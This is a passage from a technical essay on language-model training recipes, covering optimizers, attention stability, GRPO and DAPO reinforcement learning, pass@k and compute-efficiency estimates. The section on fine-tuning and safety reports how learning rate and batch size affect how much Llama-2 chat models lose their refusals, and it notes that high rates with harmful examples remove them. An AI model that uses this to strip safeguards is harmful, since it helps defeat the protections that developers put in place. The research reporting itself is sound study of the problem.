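These checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later version also had a lower rate. Given Yano and colleagues' results, that alone might have caused the drop. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero for each one. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, models trained longer degraded more. At first the improvement from extra pretraining outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage grew faster and perplexity after the noise began to rise. Fine-tuning at a fixed, sufficiently high learning rate had the same effect. Lower rates delayed it but could also limit how much the model learned.

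The problem may arise only after extremely long training. Springer and colleagues found no such drop in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, so the larger model may not have reached the turning point. LLM-jp-4's 8-billion-parameter model is between the two, at about 1,200.

Higher weight decay may help keep a model adaptable. Han and colleagues found that the best weight decay for fine-tuning was often higher than the value that gave the lowest loss. In two smaller Llama-2 models, for example, loss was lowest at 0.5, but fine-tuned results were best at 1.0. They also found that higher weight decay reduced overfitting and made different kinds of input easier to separate using the model's internal signals. But the best value for fine-tuning fell from 1.0 at 20 training tokens per parameter to 0.3 at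 140. It may fall further for models that train as long as OLMo-1B did, so a large weight decay is not a general remedy for overtraining.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

The optimizer used in pretraining also affects which optimizer works best afterwards. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, researchers pretrained GPT-2 Small with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned each version with both. Across many learning rates, they compared how much a model learned about mathematics, code or following instructions with how much worse it became at predicting the original web text. At the same level of learning, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer always caused the least forgetting. AdamW also beat Muon when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics, as expected, since Meta had pretrained it with AdamW. They had no Muon-pretrained model of that size for the reverse comparison.

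Their explanation starts from the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer's outputs on the original text. If $x$ is an input to the layer and $\Delta W$ is the change in its weights, forgetting is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2\right]$$

Models pretrained with AdamW tend to have sparser layer inputs, with a few large entries and many small ones, than models pretrained with Muon. Take two inputs of length 1, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. An Adam-like update that moves every weight by $\eta$ can change each output by at most $\eta$ for the sparse input, but by up to $2\eta$ for the spread-out one. A Muon-like update limits the change in the whole output vector to $\eta$ in both cases. This is a worst-case calculation, but it helps explain why AdamW does more damage to a model pretrained with Muon.

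Fine-tuning also removed much of Muon's lead. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model's loss on the mathematics problems was 3.20, compared with 3.51 for AdamW. After each model was fine-tuned with its original optimizer, Muon was slightly behind on mathematics, slightly ahead on code and clearly ahead on following instructions. The researchers suspect that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning the underlying patterns, which would hurt more when there is little data.

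These results are hard to reconcile with *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, which found little lasting harm from switching optimizers. Both findings could be right if the harm is greatest in short fine-tuning runs. In that case, a tester who fine-tunes a Muon-trained model with AdamW out of habit could elicit less of its capability than someone who knows the original recipe.

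### Stable attention and idle layers

Normalization can determine whether training produces a usable model to fine-tune. Each attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it quadruples if the weights that produce both vectors double. Large scores make attention hard for the gradient to adjust. When two tokens' scores differ by 2, the softmax gives them weights of 88% and 12%, and the gradient can still shift attention between them. At a difference of 20, the second token's weight is about two billionths and almost no gradient remains. If a later update reverses the order of the scores, the output can change suddenly, and the loss may spike or never recover.

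Query-key normalization prevents this by fixing the size of both vectors. Clipping intervenes only when a score gets too large. If the largest score in an attention head is $S_{\max}$ and the limit is $\tau$, the developer rescales the query and key weights after an update:

$$\gamma = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

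With a limit of 100 and a largest score of 400, $\gamma$ is one quarter. Both sets of weights shrink by half, which brings the score back to 100.

Moonshot AI used this method with Muon for Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. In its 2025 technical report, the company describes a smaller run with ordinary Muon in which the scores rose above 1,000. With clipping, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. No full-size run without clipping exists for comparison, so nobody can say how much of K2's ability depends on clipping.

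Some models complete training without either method. The LLM-jp developers used query-key normalization in their 32-billion-parameter model but not in the 8-billion-parameter one, and both completed training. However, a recipe that works at a small scale may not work at a larger one. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with an AdamW recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, but the loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps and the developers had to change the recipe partway through.

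The position of the normalization matters too. Most language models normalize the input to each layer and add the layer's output to a running total:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell))$$

Normalization gives every layer an input of about the same size, so each layer adds an output of roughly similar size to a running total that keeps growing. If the outputs were independent and each had length 1, the total would have length 8 after 64 layers, and the next layer's output would be only an eighth as long as the total.

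*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Sun, Song and colleagues, argues that the running total of layer outputs can grow so fast with depth that the deepest layers have almost no effect. This would explain why removing some deep layers from existing models does little harm. The study slows the growth by multiplying the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In its experiments, this lowered the pretraining loss, and the benefit carried over to fine-tuning. The compute estimate $6ND$ counts a layer's parameters in full even if the layer has almost no effect, so two models with the same estimated compute can differ in how much of it improved the model.

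### Does fine-tuning have to weaken safety?

Fine-tuning can also undo earlier training. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals. The damage depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gives results for Llama-2-7b-Chat after one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests were highly harmful. The table shows the rates afterwards.

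| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of the problem. They fine-tuned the same model on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, while varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches that contribute to each update. They then tested it with harmful requests from AdvBench. The model gave unsafe answers 15.96% of the time with standard settings and 4.62% with the best settings, while its instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, unsafe answers fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the instruction-following score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

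Kim and colleagues think a model's refusals survive only small changes to its weights, while its general abilities survive larger ones. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared well before the ability to follow instructions did. Large or noisy updates could therefore remove the refusals while the model still seemed to work normally.

They also tried keeping a moving average of the weights during fine-tuning, which reduced unsafe answers on Dolly to 2.70%:

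$$\bar\theta_t = 0.25\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.75\,\theta_t$$

They attribute this to the average retaining the original model's weights. But by this formula, the original weights' share shrinks by a factor of four at every step and is about one millionth after ten. The method may still help by smoothing the last few updates.

The main result also has limits. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained certain refusal phrases, although ratings by another language model also improved. On prompts designed to get around refusals, the best settings reduced unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.85%. The score on harmless but complicated prompts fell from 80.48 to 74.76, so some of the apparent safety may come from the model being less helpful in general. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. The choice of data can matter more than the settings, since training on 15,000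 examples from a third dataset, ORCA, led to no unsafe answers.

Later work supports the link with the learning rate but suggests that safer settings may reduce accuracy on the new task. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), lower rates did less damage to the refusals of Qwen3-8B. However, *DataRx* (2026) found that higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the new task, and suggests that studies using low rates may have underestimated the risk. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would tend to choose the less safe settings. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because researchers usually run such experiments only once, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes.

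Pretraining may matter here as well. Han and colleagues included a safety dataset among their fine-tuning tasks and again got better results from models pretrained with more weight decay than usual. But careful settings mainly protect developers who want to keep a model's refusals, since someone who wants to remove them can choose a high learning rate and harmful examples.

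## How much more can a better reinforcement-learning recipe draw from one base model?

A better reinforcement-learning recipe can draw much more from the same base model. In one well-documented case, five changes raised a model's score on a mathematics exam from 30% to 50%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes to reinforcement learning much of the gap in capability score between OpenAI's o3 (149) and GPT-4o (127), which have about the same pretraining loss. Researchers still disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or makes latent ones reliable. The answer affects how much testers can learn from a base model.

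### Learning from answers a program can check

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run tests on code. A common method is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $R_i$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
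3. GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

4. An optimizer raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for those with a negative $A_i$.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. PPO, an older method, needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computation.

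Developers often update the model several times on the same answers, which could push it too far in one direction. GRPO therefore limits the change. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the current probability of token $t$ in answer $i$, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO calculates

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

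Training adjusts the model to increase the objective, which is the average of $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens in each answer and then over all the answers. The term $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalizes drift from the starting model, and many recipes leave it out. The clip function limits $r_{i,t}$ to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a right answer had a probability of 10%, raising that to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further doesn't, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the token was in a wrong answer, the same happens once its probability falls below 8%.

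### Twenty points from five changes

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. The base model scored close to zero. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 30%, averaged over 32 tries at each problem. They then added five changes one after another.

| Change | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
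| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalize very long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Average the loss over tokens, not answers | 42 | +1 |
| Replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | +8 |

The last change gave the largest gain. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO drops such questions and samples others until the batch is full.

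Three of the changes concern length. The original recipe penalized answers that were cut off at the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first ignored these answers, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. DAPO also weights all tokens equally, whereas GRPO gives every answer the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer.

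DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability, which helps unlikely tokens. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise little beyond 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted. If every round pushed a token up to the limit, going from 1% to 50% would take 16 rounds with the new limit instead of 22. In practice, the change kept the model's answers more varied.

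The individual gains are less certain than the total. One point on this exam is less than a third of a problem, Yu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and each gain may depend on the order of the changes. The total also depends on the baseline, since DeepSeek had already reached 47% with the same base model, though in twice as many training steps.

DAPO's advantage was much smaller in another setting. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On held-out competition problems, GRPO scored 25.1%, DAPO 26.5% and the best method, RLOO, 28.1%. Part of DAPO's 20-point gain may therefore depend on using a larger model that writes long answers, or on starting from a weak recipe. DAPO also needed three to six times as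 many sampled answers per batch, though Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed because their model needed fewer steps.

### Speed and ceiling

A single score can't show whether a recipe is faster or would stay ahead however long training continued. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate the two. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out ones. To each run, they fitted the curve

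$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of correct answers after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. The model makes half its total gain by $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours. After 8,000 hours, it scores 52% if $B$ is 1 and 58% if $B$ is 2. A recipe with a ceiling of 50% would never reach either score.

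Some choices mainly affected speed. For example, letting the model keep writing answers while training continued, instead of alternating between the two, reached about the same ceiling sooner. How rewards were scaled also made little difference to the ceiling. Other choices raised it, including larger batches, longer answers and a different loss function. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain well beyond the variation of about 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues saw across three runs of their final recipe.

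But a choice that raises the ceiling in one recipe may not do so in another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Going back to the less precise final layer, or to DAPO's loss function, now made little difference to the ceiling. Several settings probably prevent the same instability, so each matters less when the others are in place. The more precise final layer still helped when they trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

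Short experiments can also favor the wrong recipe. Smaller batches and shorter answers looked better early on, but larger batches and longer answers overtook them. Khatri and colleagues address this by fitting a curve to early scores and extrapolating. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted the score at 100,000.

Such forecasts are less reliable elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve and one without a ceiling to two training runs. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the compute, one run leveled off, while the other followed the curve without a ceiling more closely. A ceiling estimated before a run starts to level off is therefore quite uncertain. Predictions were good for mathematics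 but worse for coding and planning.

### Why small rounding errors matter

The final layer's precision matters because developers usually run two programs, a fast one to generate answers and another to train the model. Both use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ should start at exactly 1, but this mismatch shifts it before the model has learned anything.

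Between 1 and 2, neighboring numbers are 1/128 apart in the common bf16 format and 1/1,024 apart in fp16, another 16-bit format. The disadvantage of fp16 is its much smaller range. In *Relax* (2026), switching a 4-billion-parameter model to fp16 reduced the average mismatch in a token's log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. If these errors were random and independent, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would typically be off by a factor of 1.5 with bf16 and 1.05 with fp16.

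The evidence is mixed on whether training in fp16 raises the performance a model can ultimately reach. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports significantly better performance with several reinforcement-learning methods. In *Relax*, the fp16 model began to earn positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards were similar.

Rounding can also erase updates, the problem named in the title of *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026). Neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01. Yu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, so a typical update moves a weight by about a sixtieth of that gap. A more precise copy of the weights can accumulate these small changes, but a bf16 copy that generates answers stays the same until the total is large enough to change the rounded value.

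### Counting successes with pass@k

The dispute over new and latent abilities centers on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Researchers usually sample more answers than they need and calculate the average over all possible groups of $k$. If $c$ of $n$ answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

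If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them include no right answer, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%.

A model can improve at pass@1 but get worse at pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second.

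| Tries | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 821 held-out mathematics problems as GRPO training continued.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
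|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one raised its scores however many tries it was given, so other training could extend the base model's limits.

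With many tries, a model can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Their claim that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning is less well supported, because one of the main analyses behind it used only two problems.

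### New abilities or latent ones?

Yue and colleagues may also have stopped training too early. ProRL, a 2025 study, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. But ProRL also changed the range of tasks, and pass@256 was still falling when Yue and colleagues stopped training.

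Newer evidence suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues most often found that pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

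Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the model used before and after training. The average number per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, merely changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

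Reinforcement learning can get most of its gain by changing a small share of a model's tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its most likely next token differed from that of a version trained with reinforcement learning, they inserted the trained model's choice. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start its solutions with "Alright" raised pass@1 to 13.2%.

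The inserted tokens contain information that the base model lacked, so this result is not clear evidence of latent ability. Inserting "Wait" according to a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, reduced pass@1 to 4.5%, so the choice of token and its timing both seem to matter. With 256 tries, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, although the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

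The strongest case for new abilities comes from combining skills, but the results conflict. If a model can do two things separately but never puts them together, a successful combination could reasonably count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build solutions absent from the base model by improving the steps the model can already do. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning helped a model extend combinations it had seen in fine-tuning to longer ones, but did nothing for a model that knew only the separate skills. The training tasks matter too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on mixed tasks taught models to switch between skills, while practice on single skills gave little or no benefit.

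*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for such conflicts. Qu taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to increase its first digit by three, but not to combine the two operations. All three did each operation almost perfectly but failed every combined test problem, even with 64 tries. Reinforcement learning then did not help two of them, but it raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48% at pass@1.

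Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, according to its training records. Those successes gave GRPO something to reward. The other two models also improved after Qu fine-tuned them on 100 examples of combined operations, which gave them some successes to start from. Pass@1 for one of these two models rose from 6% to 45%.

This fits the mathematics of GRPO, since a group of answers that are all wrong produces no gradient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle and proposes training on a planned sequence of problems to overcome it. The obstacle also helps explain a result in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), which tracked 60 skills in models that carry out command-line tasks. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare afterwards.

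Earlier training stages can also affect the outcome. According to Qu, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@k when applied directly to pretraining checkpoints. When applied after fine-tuning, it mostly made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve. So the order of stages may partly determine whether a model seems to gain new abilities.

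### What this means for testing a base model

If reinforcement learning only brings out latent abilities, testers can estimate its potential by giving the base model many tries, since one is far too few. Yue and colleagues' base model scored 10.2% with one try per problem (pass@1), and training raised this to 28.3%. Before training, the model scored 69.1% with 256 tries (pass@256), well above the trained model's one-try score. Testers also need a reliable way to recognize a right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, which is easier for a mathematics problem than for a laboratory procedure.

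Even then, the number of tries may be too small. If Gemma solved each of those six training problems only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 tries. Qu's test of combined problems used 9,600 tries in total, so at that rate it would probably have found no successes. A tester would need about 64,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

If reinforcement learning can add abilities, no number of tries on the base model can set a firm limit on what a better recipe could achieve. Testing the component skills separately doesn't reliably predict the gains either. Two of Qu's models had both skills and still learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Others failed almost every separate test of one skill and still solved under 1% of the combined problems at pass@1 after fine-tuning on 300 combined examples. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores to between 17% and 40%.

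The more direct approach is to run reinforcement learning before the test, but the result depends on the recipe. A tester who had used ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B would have measured 30% on AIME, 20 points below DAPO's score. A full attempt can also require a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That is a small addition for a developer but far more than most outside testers could afford.

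## How much compute does a better recipe save?

Changing only the optimizer saves little compute if the old optimizer was well tuned. In a careful comparison of Muon with AdamW, the saving fell from nearly 30% in very small models to under 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. Many improvements together save far more, and estimates of the combined saving range from less than twofold to about sixfold a year. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the largest developers' progress comes from the recipe.

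The efficiency gain of a new recipe is the compute that the old recipe needs to reach a given loss $L$, divided by the compute that the new one needs:

$$g(L) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(L)}{C_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

A gain of $g = 2$ means the new recipe needs half the compute. If both recipes train models of the same size and use the same compute per step, $g$ is the ratio of their training tokens.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large savings, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A common approximation is

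$$L = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove. If a new recipe lowers the rest, $L - E$, by 5% at the same compute and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the gain is $(1/0.95)^{1/\alpha}$. That is 1.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.15, but 2.8 if $\alpha$ is 0.05. It is safer to train with both recipes at several budgets and read the gain off the two curves.

### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

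Moonshot AI claimed in 2025 that the Muon optimizer needs about half as much compute as AdamW. Wen and colleagues listed eight other new methods with claimed twofold or threefold gains, and suspected that many of these claims relied on weak baselines. They got a gain of up to twofold by changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe for a model with 100 million parameters.

Suppose AdamW needs 20 billion tokens to reach some loss with a learning rate inherited from an older paper, but 10 billion with a better one. A new, carefully tuned optimizer that needs 9 billion tokens would seem 2.2 times as efficient as AdamW if compared with the first run, but it is only 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW with the better learning rate. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because they may need different ones. For example, the best weight decay was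 about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

Wen and colleagues therefore tuned eleven optimizers separately. They adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for six combinations of model size and data amount, using models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller models. They trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, which is one to eight times the amount derived from Hoffmann and colleagues' results.

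No optimizer had a gain above 1.4. Optimizers that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2, while Muon and other matrix-based methods reached about 1.3 in models under 520 million parameters. Their gain fell from 1.4 at 100 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Muon did best with less data, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times the recommended amount of data.

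Even the 1.1 figure may be too high, because Wen and colleagues counted tokens instead of operations. Matrix-based methods need extra computation at each step, which could cancel most of the saving.

If the gain kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at about 3 billion parameters, but that extrapolation rests on two data points and I wouldn't put much weight on it. Batch size also matters. In a comparison by Semenov and colleagues (2025), two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that study's smaller batches, which held 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in their own runs. In small batches, the gradient is mostly noise, which the rival methods average out well. The largest training runs use large batches, so Muon could keep an advantage there despite its shrinking gain in small models.

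Moonshot's own tests covered only the lowest ratio of data to parameters. Kimi K2 shows that Muon works with a trillion parameters, but without a matching AdamW run, nobody can say how much compute Muon saved.

### Thirty-one times faster in small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a better idea of the combined effect of many small changes. Contestants train a model about the size of GPT-2 Small on a fixed collection of web text and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

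In this case, the time saved was mostly a saving in compute. Faster software can shorten a run without removing any operations, but better use of the chips accounts for a factor of only about 1.1. The rest came from needing fewer operations.

Contestants found most of the speedup in existing research. Ideas they took unchanged from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of about 6.7, ideas they adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup, though sorting the records into groups takes some judgment. Muon, which arrived with the third record, is one of the invented ideas, so it can't have contributed much more than 1.6. That fits Wen and colleagues' results for models of this size.

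The annual rate depends on the starting date. Over the 22 months of the contest, a factor of 31 is equivalent to a factor of about 6.5 a year. But the starting point was close to the 2019 recipe for GPT-2, and contestants spent the first 20 records mostly catching up with published research. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain is a factor of 1.6 a year.

By March 2026, four records were credited to an AI agent together with a human. One agent made the loss faster to calculate, and another improved how the code reads memory. A third sped up training across several chips and adjusted the connections that skip layers. The fourth, called Station, raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. It also found that for months the compiled code had not applied one of the settings, which the human contestants had missed.

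None of the four contributions was a deep new idea, but most recent human contributions weren't either. There is also no documentation of how much compute the agents used, how many of their attempts failed or how closely people directed them. Four records are too few to compare agents with people, and the agents' models are now old.

The contest is a poor guide to the savings at a frontier developer. Contestants can tune every setting for one small model and one target. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest and led the work on Muon, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. A version of the contest that uses a 350-million-parameter model has produced similar gains, but that model is still tiny by current standards.

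### Data or recipe?

Contestants in the speedrun can't choose better training text, so its results can't be used to compare the effects of recipe and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a state-of-the-art open model recipe and a state-of-the-art public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

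They then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. At the largest budget, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes a gain of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent. Adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores, so multiplying the gains to get about 44 is a reasonable approximation.

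Patel and Han couldn't compare models by their losses, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. They instead used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. This makes the results noisier and may overstate the benefit of better data. Modern filters often select text that has been shown to raise scores on tests like these, so part of the 12-fold gain could reflect a better match between the training text and the tests.

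The recipe gain of 3.7 is much smaller than the speedrun's 31, probably in part because contestants optimized everything for a single target, while Patel and Han used general recipes designed for larger models. The speedrun also includes inventions from late 2025 and early 2026.

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that recipes matter little. They think many recipe improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. A change that prevents a loss spike in a huge model may save no compute in a small one that was already stable. They also expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Very strict filtering can even do harm, because developers may run out of text and have to repeat it many times.

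### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements, such as a better balance between model size and training text, save more compute the larger the training run. Suppose two developers start from the same small model, and one follows the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues while the other follows the balance that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Their models will differ in size by a factor of 1.7 after one tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of more than 5 after three. Correcting the 2020 rule therefore saves little compute until runs are much larger than the starting point.

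Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The gain is 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 at $10^{25}$. The underlying difference could be slight. If a new recipe raises the exponent in the scaling law from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$, the gain grows as

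$$g \propto C^{\alpha'/\alpha - 1}$$

An exponent just 11% larger would be enough to take the gain from 1.1 to 4 over that range.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from algorithmic changes made between 2012 and 2023. Most changes had about the same effect at every scale, but the largest gains came from two whose effect grows with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance of model size and data. They estimate a total gain of 155-fold at around $10^{18}$ FLOP, and more for larger runs.

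This makes it hard to define a single rate of efficiency progress, because an improvement that helps little today may help a lot once developers have more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts results from many tests on a common scale and estimates an overall gain of about sixfold a year. The table compares this estimate with the annual rates that the other totals imply.

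| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, data only | 2019–2025 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han, both | 2019–2025 | 44 | 1.9 |
| Speedrun, counted from GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 31 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at $10^{18}$ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155 | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | | | 6 |

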